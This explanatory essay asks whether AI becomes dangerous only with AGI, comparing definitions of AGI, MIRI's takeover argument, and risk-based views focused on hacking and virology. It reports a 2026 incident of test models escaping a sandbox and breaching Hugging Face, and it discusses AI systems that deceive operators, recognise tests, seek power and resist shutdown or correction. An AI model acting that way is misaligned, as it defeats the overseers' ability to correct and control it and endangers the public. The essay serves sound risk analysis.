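# Does AI become dangerous only once artificial general intelligence exists, and what does the answer mean for risk planning?

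## What "general", "narrow" and "dangerous" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies aim to build it. A catastrophe, as used here, is harm on a global or civilisational scale, as distinct from serious harm that societies recover from. Some people who fear a catastrophe from AI expect the danger to begin only once AGI exists. Others expect it earlier, from systems that are strong in one hazardous field or that speed up the building of stronger ones. A third group doubts that any single threshold matters. The disagreement affects planning because safeguards take time to build, and a government that expects danger in ten years will start on them later than one that expects it next year.

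The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about definitions. Narrow AI is AI built for one field or a few, such as chess or protein design. The classic example is Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, and the term AGI arose partly in reaction to such systems. Some researchers around 2000 thought their field had become too focused on single tasks and wanted a name for its original aim, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg came up with "AGI" in 2002, according to jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)*. Goertzel's demanding definition included some self-understanding and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system at its creation.

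A general-purpose model falls between the chess computer and AGI. People can use it for many tasks, whether or not it counts as AGI. The language models behind ChatGPT are the familiar example. Breadth is separate from skill. Musser points out in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence would rank very high on both scales, since it means AI far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Today's models are hard to place on either scale because the same model can be superhuman at one task and weak at another.

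Neither breadth nor skill alone makes a system dangerous. A calculator is harmless however good it gets at arithmetic, but a system equally specialised in pathogen design would not be. The term "dangerous capability" therefore refers to an ability that could enable or cause a catastrophe. OpenAI believes its model GPT-6 Astra has one. Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that the company rated Astra "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

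Such an ability can do harm by two routes. In misuse, people use AI to do harm on purpose. In loss of control, AI systems act against human wishes in ways people cannot stop. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an incident that had some features of loss of control but was nowhere near a catastrophe. Models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The two routes plausibly require different things from the AI. A human attacker supplies the goal, patience and resources and needs AI only for the missing skill, while a system that escapes control has to supply most of that itself.

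### Four ways of defining AGI

The phrase "most cognitive tasks" is vague, and people define AGI in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. Four of them represent most of the range.

One definition of artificial general intelligence, in OpenAI's charter, covers systems that work largely on their own and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". This definition is appealing because work can be observed and priced, but "most" could mean most tasks, most hours or most wages, and a system could meet one of these standards without meeting the others. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits the charter's wording into two requirements, breadth and autonomy, and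 compares Astra's published results with them. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with many steps. Its abilities are very broad but its reliability is uneven, and the charter sets no passing score.

Surveys of AI researchers usually use human professions as the benchmark instead, defining the target as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had proposed a similar employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. A profession includes dealing with colleagues, handling unusual cases and, for nurses or electricians, working with one's hands, so a system could do most paid desk work and still not meet the survey definition. A rival definition sets a much higher standard by comparing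 the machine with the best human professionals rather than a typical worker. Small changes of this sort can shift forecasts enormously. In one survey, the median date for "full automation of labor" was 69 years later than the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task.

In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed a method from psychology to measure general intelligence in AI. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested account of human cognition, to split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted existing psychological tests for machines. Measured against a well-educated adult, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with a serious deficit in long-term memory. Several newer models have followed GPT-5, so its score doesn't describe the latest systems. The method still shows where a system falls short,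 which a yes-or-no answer would not. It is less useful for judging danger, since a poor memory score does not make a model any worse at finding software flaws.

The remaining definition is based on autonomy, meaning that AGI can form its own complex goals and pursue them in many domains without a human specifying the methods. Sarma and colleagues note that a system might pass an economic test but lack the independent pursuit of goals that raises safety concerns. OpenAI's charter requires autonomy for AGI, but Google DeepMind researchers, who proposed a set of "levels of AGI", grade autonomy on a separate scale and don't require it. The two companies could therefore disagree about whether a highly capable system that only follows instructions is AGI.

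So whether AGI exists today depends on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that it already did, because language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who championed AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn better from far less reading. After using Astra, Goertzel found that it did only what he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object to inferring general intelligence from benchmark scores at all. They argue that the term originally meant flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that those who announce its arrival have quietly redefined it. They have a point about the history, but the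 early definitions were too imprecise to settle a case like Astra's.

### The declarations of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried reports that at the press briefing the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes him at the same briefing calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, describing the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. Earlier in the year he had said he was "70 to 80% there".

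Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of the chips OpenAI used to train Astra, had no such hesitation. On 6 September he posted "AGI has arrived", along with congratulations and the news that 400,000 more processors were on the way. The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI* carries the full post, which doesn't define AGI. He had already announced AGI once in 2026, and that time he gave a modest definition. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he meant an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Both men profit if the world believes them, which is a reason to ask for a test, though they may still be right.

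*Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a scholarly association, observes that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and that no test is generally accepted in the field. It then compares Astra with proposed tests going back to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to converse like a human. The others include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must make something its designers cannot explain, Nilsson's employment test, and the coffee test, in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Some of the evidence is thin. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society could cite only earlier GPT models.

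Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed one of the stricter tests of generality. They set ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence that a system is general. Marcus estimated that OpenAI's Astra might manage one or two, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

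The most quoted result came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts an AI agent into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules and the goal. Humans can solve all of the environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the harness, the software around a model that controls its tools and memory. The lower score came from ARC Prize's standard harness, which gives every model the same bare interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. The higher score came from a "provider adapter", which also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Memory seems to matter far more here than effort, because Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning setting at "none", well above its best result in the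 standard harness.

For comparing models, 62.7% is the fair score, and it is far above the 7.8% that TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives for Astra's predecessor under the same conditions. It is also the relevant score for AGI in ARC Prize's view, since the organisation expects a future AGI to solve the benchmark in the standard harness. The higher score is more informative for judging danger, because anyone who puts a model to serious use, well-meaning or otherwise, will give it whatever memory and tools help. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI on either score. The benchmark's environments, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and closed goals.

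The word "arrived" is also ambiguous. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably affects society. AGI Society recounts that, days after the Astra launch, OpenAI published a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and verify it. The earliest of these moments matters most for safety, but it is also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

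### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"AI becomes dangerous only once AGI exists" sounds like one claim. It can mean any of these:

- **(a)** No AI catastrophe of any kind can happen before AGI.
- **(b)** Only loss of control requires AGI; misuse can reach catastrophic scale without it.
- **(c)** There is no need to prepare until AGI is close.

A person can accept any one of them and reject the other two. Someone who accepts only (a) thinks every catastrophe needs AGI, but may also think that AGI is three years away and the necessary safeguards take five, so the work is already late. Someone who accepts only (b) worries now about people misusing narrower systems, expects machines to escape human control only later, and wants to prepare for both. Accepting only (c) is the oddest combination, but it is coherent. Someone could think that weaker systems could cause a catastrophe by either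 route, and also think either that ordinary cybersecurity and public health will be enough until AGI approaches or that nobody can design useful safeguards for machines that do not exist yet.

The step people most often take without noticing is from (a) to (c). It requires two more premises, that AGI will be recognisable in advance and that the warning will be longer than the lead time. Lead time is the time from deciding to build a safeguard until it works. The events of September 2026 count against the first premise. Under (c), the time to begin has already passed if Brockman is right, but may be years away if Marcus is. A planner who waits for the two to agree is waiting for a consensus that the field has not reached in more than twenty years of arguing about the term. In wargames that RAND researchers ran in 2024, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI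 and how much time they believed they had.

How much (a) and (b) claim also depends on the definition of AGI. If the language models of 2023 were already AGI, (a) rules out almost nothing that people now fear. If AGI must be able to do nearly every human job, (a) is a strong claim, because it implies that a system able to break into well-defended networks cannot cause a catastrophe as long as it is bad at enough other things. Defining AGI by autonomy makes (b) nearly true by definition, since a system that pursues no goals of its own is unlikely to escape control. If AGI is defined as whatever first causes a catastrophe, no evidence could refute (a), but (a) would be useless to a planner.

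Sarma and colleagues explicitly reject (a). They write that dangerous capabilities "may precede AGI under any definition", and they suggest looking for them in cybersecurity, biological research and persuasion. But they predict "significant risks" in these areas, which is a weaker claim than catastrophe, so a defender of (a) can still respond. Their case against (c) is stronger because it does not depend on who is right about (a). They note that defence planners prepare for plausible and grave events without first agreeing on the odds.

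## The case that danger begins with general intelligence

The most developed argument for tying danger to general intelligence comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked for two decades on how to control machines smarter than people. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the argument in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons for pessimism. MIRI's essay *The Problem* and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, presented it again in 2025. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90% unless governments intervene aggressively and soon. But the argument has several steps, and someone can accept the early ones and still think extinction is much less likely.

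### Why a general system would be harder to contain

Stockfish, the top chess program, never eases off out of fairness, and if an opponent blocks its plan, it switches to another. MIRI uses it to show that software can pursue a goal relentlessly without having human-like desires or emotions. But a person who is losing to Stockfish can close the laptop, and the program can't prevent this because it calculates only chess positions. *In order to prepare for the impact of AI*, written by the risk researcher Seth Baum in 2018, makes the general point that narrow AI may outperform people at some tasks but stays under human control because it works in only one or a few domains.

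People can also beat a narrow system in its own field once they know its weaknesses. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Go programs that could defeat the world's best players but had weaknesses that intermediate players learned to exploit.

Neither escape would work for long against a general system. MIRI reasons that solving hard problems over a long period is essentially the same as pursuing a goal. Plans keep running into obstacles, so a system that can finish a large engineering project must be persistent and good at finding ways round them. In the system's planning, a person who gets in the way is an obstacle in the same sense as a wall. Shutting the system down or changing its goal would stop it from reaching its current one, whereas resources and influence help with almost any goal. A system that reliably picks effective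 actions will therefore tend to pick ones that keep it running and increase its power, whatever its purpose. Yudkowsky and others call this tendency instrumental convergence, and it requires no malice. MIRI thinks developers can't simply train the tendency away, because the same persistence makes the system useful.

A system with broad abilities is harder to stop because it can plan around each countermeasure. If it understands software, law and people, it can look for a way around in any of these areas, so the people trying to stop it have to guard them all.

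MIRI expects general systems to pass human ability quickly, which would make them more dangerous than if they stalled near it. In Go, programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can add computing power to a machine far more easily than evolution could enlarge a skull. At a minimum, MIRI imagines a superintelligence as a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, each doing nearly two hundred years of thinking every week, though it concedes that experiments would slow them down.

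The Go example is weaker than it looks, because a Go program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules and learn at once who won. Nobody can run a million drug trials or a million elections, so fast progress in Go gives little reason to expect fast progress in fields where feedback is slow and expensive. MIRI's points about hardware don't depend on Go, and they are the better reason to doubt that progress would stop at the human level.

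### Why methods must work at the first attempt

Yudkowsky expects that people would learn to control a superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries. He worries that they won't get those retries, because above some level of capability a failed attempt kills the people who would have learned from it. Developers therefore have to work out their methods of alignment (getting an AI to do what they intend) on systems too weak to do great harm, and those methods then have to work the first time they are used on a system strong enough to do it.

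*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes two periods, which it calls Before and After. According to a passage in Steven Adler's review of the book, the AI in the Before period cannot kill everyone or resist attempts to change its goals. In the After period, it would succeed if it tried to kill everyone, so it must never try.

Methods that work Before might fail After for several reasons. Developers usually correct a model by training against its mistakes, which they cannot do if a mistake kills them. Some problems may also be absent from weak systems. Yudkowsky's main example is a system that behaves well only to deceive its operators. Nobody has listed all the problems, but he guesses that deception appears about as early as the average one, in which case around half of them would first appear after systems had begun to deceive.

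A real opportunity to seize power is also hard to imitate in a test. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the problem to deciding whether a colleague called Bob should become dictator of a country. Making Bob the mock dictator of a town is a poor test, because the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out. Researchers could try to trick an AI into thinking it could take over, but they would learn only about systems weak enough to fall for the trick.

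On this view, developers cannot stay safe by building only weak systems either. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop anyone else from building something dangerous. He expects about five other groups to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first group to gain that ability.

The sharpest criticism comes from people who also work on alignment. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* calls the division into Before and After "anti empirical", because it means no success with today's systems could count as evidence about tomorrow's. It argues that if capabilities grow continuously, people get more than one chance, with better AI to help them each time. In the discussion below it, an alignment researcher predicts that many AIs will hold real jobs, first as interns, then as managers, and perhaps one day as mayor of a town.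 For a final betrayal to come as a surprise, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher instead expects to see failures of growing size along the way, so that if catastrophe happens anyway, humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all".

Defenders of the book answer that even gradual progress eventually produces a system that can take over. Each visible failure lets developers improve their monitoring, but the final test of that monitoring comes only when such a system exists, and nobody can repeat that test. The critic agrees that widely deployed AI could eventually do unlimited damage if all of it turned malicious at once. Both sides therefore accept that a dangerous period lies ahead, but they disagree about how much the last safe systems will resemble the first unsafe ones, which depends partly on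 whether abilities arrive suddenly. Another participant in the discussion notes that things often keep working in new conditions, as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

The one-attempt argument shows that nobody can test an alignment method under the conditions that matter most, but it doesn't show that the method will fail. Engineers have sent space probes to work in places where they could never test them, as the book's supplement acknowledges, though they had strong theories to rely on. To conclude that extinction is 90% likely, MIRI also needs its claims that current training produces unintended goals and that developers cannot reliably detect them.

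Recent evidence partly supports both sides. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describe AI behaviour that undermines human control as a major challenge to safety testing in practice. One example is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. They treat such behaviour as an early warning of loss of control, which fits the critics' prediction that problems will be visible in advance. But this behaviour also makes later tests less informative, as Yudkowsky feared.

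### Where the line falls

Despite its title, *AGI Ruin* is loose about whether the danger begins with AGI. Yudkowsky sets the threshold at a "dangerous" level of intelligence, which he explains through examples. One is a system clever enough to treat people as machinery to manipulate. Another is a system that can get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks. A system could plausibly do the latter without matching humans across most cognitive tasks, since skill at hacking and AI research might be enough. Taken literally, this example allows the danger to begin before AGI.

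MIRI's *The Problem* places the point of no return at superintelligence rather than AGI, which it says matters mainly because superintelligence is likely to follow quickly. The book and its supplement also refer to superintelligence, but the supplement separately mentions the point at which an AI can resist being aligned. A system might reach that point well before it could defeat humanity, and developers would then lose the ability to fix it while it was still fairly weak.

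The essay *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, which says it does not speak for Yudkowsky or Soares, makes generality itself the threshold. It argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, and that a system without it has no truly transformative capabilities, however impressive it looks. If that were true, it would follow almost immediately that no AI catastrophe can precede AGI. But anyone who holds this view and denies that a model like GPT-6 Astra is general has to explain why the hacking ability OpenAI reports for it is not transformative.

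Writers also disagree about what an AI with only human-level ability could do. *How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?* guesses that such systems could cause extinction if they took over their own servers and ran many fast copies of themselves. *How dangerous is human-level AI?* considers the more reassuring possibility that a human-level AI would lack the skills or starting resources for a takeover, or would judge the attempt too risky. Much of the disagreement depends on whether "human-level" refers to the ability of one worker or the combined ability of a million copies.

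### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the most acute risks come from systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Humans have all three, and he thinks the combination explains both why people are so effective and why a machine that had it could replace them wholesale. The table shows how he grades the risk.

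| Properties present | Examples | Aguirre's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| One | An auction-bidding bot (autonomy); a small language model (generality); the Go program AlphaGo (intelligence) | Least problematic |
| Two | A self-driving car (autonomy, intelligence); a limited personal assistant (autonomy, generality); a brilliant but passive question-answerer (generality, intelligence) | More useful and riskier; needs major effort to manage |
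| All three | Full AGI; superintelligence | Nobody should build it until people can do so safely |

Aguirre defines "full" AGI as a system that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. He stresses that no single human meets this standard. It is much more demanding than matching humans at most tasks, so a system could count as AGI in the ordinary sense and still fall short of his danger zone. Beyond that zone, he expects AI to take power from its owners, even if they built it to gain an advantage over rivals. This is the theme of his later paper, *Control Inversion*, which Clark (2025) summarises in *Import AI 435*.

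The scheme explains why a system that answers questions brilliantly and then stops is less dangerous than an equally intelligent one that acts for weeks without supervision. A single scale of intelligence hides this difference. The scheme's weakness is that developers can add autonomy later. Aguirre describes how "scaffolding", much the same thing as a harness, can give a model tools and connect it to other models. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much such software can matter. A regulator may therefore inspect a passive model with only two of the three properties, and users may add the third within days. Aguirre also accepts that his categories are points on continuous scales, so the danger zone has no sharp boundary.

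### "Too far off to worry about"

Sceptics have started from the same premise, that only human-level AI could be catastrophic, but concluded that worrying can wait because such AI is a distant prospect. Baum reported in 2018 that Oren Etzioni, of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and Margaret Boden, of the University of Sussex, held this view, thinking that human-level AI might be possible in the distant future but that it was far too early to worry. Selmer Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Drew McDermott of Yale went further and argued that AI could never outsmart humanity. Baum disagreed with all four but called such sceptics distinguished scholars whose opinions deserved serious attention.

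Waiting can be a sensible policy if AI passes through the range of human intelligence slowly. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a case in which some people remain smarter than the machines for fifty years after AI reaches average human intelligence. During that time, people could work with AI systems as equals, test and reprogram them, and build institutions for living alongside them. Planners decades from now would also have far more to work with than planners today. If AI passes through the human range quickly, people would lose most of that time to prepare.

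The premise that AGI is far off is harder to defend now than when Baum wrote. His example of an unusually general system was AlphaZero, a program that had mastered Go, chess and shogi. By September 2026 people were arguing about whether AGI had already arrived. Even if it had not, the case for waiting would still be weak, because it requires AGI to be in the distant future. Bringsjord and McDermott's position is less affected, since a claim of impossibility does not depend on a date.

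Even in 2018, AGI's distance in time did not by itself justify inaction. Baum pointed out that the US Congress had asked NASA to track large asteroids, although the chance of a collision is around one in 5,000 per century. He thought the chance of an AGI catastrophe over the coming century could be as high as one in 100, or even one in ten. He based these rough estimates on the pace of research and the strength of expert concern. Even the lower estimate would have to be fifty times too high before AGI deserved less attention than asteroids.

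A newer kind of scepticism does not rely on AGI being far away. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found bold claims that often lacked support. Many papers defined the threat in terms of contests between humans and machines, or machine consciousness, and few discussed infrastructure, company power or politics. Bareis and colleagues would rather study how societies are embedding AI now than the worst imaginable outcome. Their criticism of contests applies to MIRI, which leans heavily on chess and Go, but MIRI's argument requires only that systems choose effective actions, not that they be conscious. The review also left out books and blogs, where Yudkowsky and his colleagues have made much of their case, so it is better evidence about the academic literature than about the most careful versions of the argument.

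### Loss of control, or every catastrophe?

Even if every step of MIRI's argument is correct, it does not support claim (a), that no AI catastrophe of any kind can happen before AGI. The point about narrow systems assumes that people are trying to contain them, but someone who wants to do harm will instead do the parts the system cannot. A program that could only design pathogens would be no threat if left alone on a server, but a capable user could supply the planning, the laboratory and the intent. In Aguirre's terms, the machine needs only intelligence, because the human supplies the autonomy and generality.

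Aguirre accepts this in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. He writes that a rich person with bad intentions could already try to hire chemists to make weapons, but would struggle to find willing ones. AI could provide the same skill without the reluctance. He thinks better safeguards may be enough where developers control access to a model, but not once they release a powerful model for anyone to modify. On whether people can manage such tools, he answers "a clear…maybe", and only for systems comparable to the most advanced ones of early 2025.

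Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have since outperformed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of capabilities relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that users can consistently get around these models' safeguards. High benchmark scores don't show that the models could cause a catastrophe, so (a) could still be true. But (a) would need its own defence, perhaps that making a weapon takes practical skills no chatbot can teach, and MIRI's argument does not include one.

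The argument gives much better support to claim (b), that only loss of control requires AGI, but an AI might still become uncontrollable before it becomes general. *Uncontrollable AI as an Existential Risk* defines an uncontrollable AI as one that can get around nearly all human measures to correct or restrict it. An AI that surpassed humans at everything would presumably qualify, but so might one that surpassed them only at the things that matter in a conflict. Karl von Wendt argues in *Where are the red lines for AI?* that the threshold for uncontrollability must lie below human level in most domains. He reasons that by the time a machine equalled people at general problem-solving, its speed, memory and access to data would already put it far ahead of them.

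*When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* illustrates the objection with chess. When a chess program first beat the world's best players, they probably still had better intuition. The program won because it could search far more moves. An AI might likewise make up for poor judgement by working faster or by trying every promising idea at once. Someone waiting for its judgement to equal that of humans could then miss the point at which it becomes dangerous.

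MIRI can reply that chess makes narrow skill look more powerful than it is. Search works there because the rules are fixed and nothing from outside the board can intervene. Seizing and keeping control of the world would involve people, machines and institutions that respond in unexpected ways, and a system with a serious blind spot would sooner or later fail because of it, as the Go programs did. This is a good reason to think that a lasting takeover requires a broad range of skills, but a weaker reason to think that it requires human-level ability at most tasks, which MIRI does not really claim. MIRI expects weak AI systems to have a strange mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills, and its argument depends on whether a system could defeat humanity, regardless of its ability at unrelated tasks such as poetry.

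On that reading, the argument withstands the objection, but the arrival of AGI is no longer a useful warning sign. What matters is when a system becomes able to defeat attempts to correct it, and neither a company's announcement nor a score on a general test would reliably show that this had happened. MIRI thinks a wait-and-see approach is probably not survivable, partly because the point of no return is so hard to predict, and it wants governments to build the means to halt AI development before it is needed.

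## The case that single capabilities become dangerous first

MIRI's argument is about a machine that could defeat humanity by itself. Alexey Turchin, who studies global risks at the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, uses a broader definition of dangerous AI. In *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030* (2021), he calls an AI dangerous if it is powerful enough to create a risk of global catastrophe, alone or by helping someone else. He chose this definition to avoid arguments about whether a system is general, conscious or at human level. Such an AI may or may not be AGI. It could fail Turing's imitation game because it lacks some human trait, and Turchin suspects that this gap might even make it more dangerous.

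The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote about a "decisive" strategic advantage, which is enough for complete world domination. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (2018) added a "major" strategic advantage, which is enough to threaten a catastrophe that kills at least ten million people. People worry about superintelligence because they assume it would have the skills to take over the world. Sotala points out that a system with only those skills would be just as worrying. He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, and accepts that there are probably other dangerous capabilities.

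The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* reviews 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI and puts those that focus on critical capabilities in a "risk-based" group. Turchin's definition belongs there. Such definitions address what planners care about, but they could class the same model as dangerous one year and harmless the next. As Sotala notes, the biological skill an AI would need to pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are.

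### Why the bar may be falling

Turchin treats killing all humans as a problem whose difficulty depends on the available tools. Better technology for reading and making DNA, for example, makes the problem easier for any malicious agent, human or machine. The intelligence required for a catastrophe therefore falls while the intelligence of AI rises, and the dangerous period begins when the two meet. He contrasts this with Yudkowsky's earlier assumption that a machine would need something as advanced as molecular nanotechnology. Sotala similarly argues that whoever has the authority to launch a large nuclear arsenal could start a world war with only ordinary human intelligence.

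The argument's weakness is that tools also help defenders. Cheaper DNA technology speeds up vaccines and the detection of new diseases, and Turchin does not measure the net effect. He also observes that if the intelligence needed to destroy humanity fell below the human level, people could do it without any AI. So AI makes the most difference to tasks slightly too hard for the people who want to attempt them.

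### Different catastrophes at different levels

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort several dozen scenarios by how powerful the AI is and by who or what causes the disaster. They count only human extinction or the end of civilisation, a stricter standard than Sotala's.

| Level | The AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Strong in one domain, or able to run robots; cannot improve itself unaided | An accident in critical infrastructure; help with dangerous biotechnology; world dominance for the owner |
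| Young | Slightly above human level and improving itself | A revolt against its creators; a staged disaster that helps it escape |
| Mature | Superintelligent and in control of the Earth | Pursuit of a goal that leaves no room for people; conflict between two AIs |

With narrow AI, the danger usually comes from people who make a mistake, want to kill, or accept a small risk of disaster for profit. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that methods for controlling a superintelligence would probably not work for narrow AI, because narrow AI depends on the people around it. If they are right, even a complete solution to the problem MIRI works on would leave these earlier dangers in place.

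Their caveats limit what the classification can show about narrow AI. They think malicious software with some narrow AI would not cause extinction if it attacked only one kind of system. It would have to reach almost all computers or strike at the same time as many similar programs, and its makers would have to want maximum damage. If the threat grew gradually, antivirus companies could prepare and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems. The researchers also expect the risk to peak later, between the first self-improving AI and an AI gaining global power. The classification therefore shows that extinction before AGI is conceivable, but they leave the probabilities of the scenarios to future work. A catastrophe by Sotala's standard of ten million deaths would be easier to reach.

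### Three capabilities in place of AGI

Turchin's definition describes what to fear but gives a regulator nothing to test. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, provide a short list. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want policy to depend on three critical capabilities:

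- highly sophisticated cyberattacks
- expert-level virology
- fully autonomous AI research and development

Some argue that the term AGI is too vague to guide policy because AI abilities arrive unevenly. In 2024, models could solve complex physics problems but could not reliably count the letter "r" in "strawberry". A system might become a national security concern while people still refused to call it AGI because it could not fold clothes or drive a car.

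Virology is on the list because pathogens copy themselves, so a small release can become a worldwide disaster. Hendrycks and colleagues point to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with a chemical weapon in Tokyo in 1995. They think a similar group could do far worse with AI guidance. Attacks on power and water systems now require a state or very skilled operatives, but AI with advanced hacking abilities could put them within reach of many more people.

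Unlike AI skill in virology or hacking, automated AI research harms nobody directly, but it could produce stronger systems faster than people can make them safe. A defender of claim (a), that no AI catastrophe can happen before AGI, could accept it as a warning sign and still expect AGI to arrive before the catastrophe. The challenge to (a) therefore comes from virology and hacking.

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* addresses people who ignore the subject because they doubt that AGI is near. It argues that a malicious expert needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities, and that if progress stays uneven, the first society-wide risks will probably come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Some of its other examples are weaker. Translators have lost work, and a flattering version of ChatGPT may have contributed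 to several suicides, but neither is close to a catastrophe. The essay acknowledges this and suggests only that such harms could grow.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, took a similar view in February 2026 at a summit in India, where he was presenting the International AI Safety Report. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that Bengio called the idea of AGI reaching human level "meaningless", because future systems would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". He said AI might well have dangerous capabilities already and that careful scientific evaluation was needed to find out.

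Days earlier, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said that AGI was about five to eight years away. Bengio and Hassabis could both be right. But a government that timed its biological and cyber defences to Hassabis's estimate could be years late for the dangers Bengio had in mind.

### All of ten, or any of three

An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap could be. Suppose that AGI requires ten abilities and that any one of three of them is enough to make a system dangerous. Suppose also that, by a certain date, each ability has arrived with probability 0.3, independently of the others. The probability of AGI is then

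0.3^10 ≈ 0.000006,

or about one in 170,000. A system avoids being dangerous only if it lacks all three dangerous abilities, which has probability 0.7^3. The probability of danger is therefore

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 0.66.

If each ability has instead arrived with probability 0.8, the figures are about 0.11 for AGI and 0.99 for danger.

Most of this gap comes from assuming that the abilities arrive independently. If they always arrive together, AGI and danger are each as likely as any single ability, and the gap disappears. The "half linked" rows below show a case in between, with a one-half chance that all ten abilities arrive together or not at all and a one-half chance that they arrive independently.

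| Invented case | Each ability at 0.3 | Each ability at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, independent abilities | 0.000006 | 0.11 |
| Danger, independent abilities | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| AGI, half linked | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Danger, half linked | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| AGI or danger, always together | 0.30 | 0.80 |

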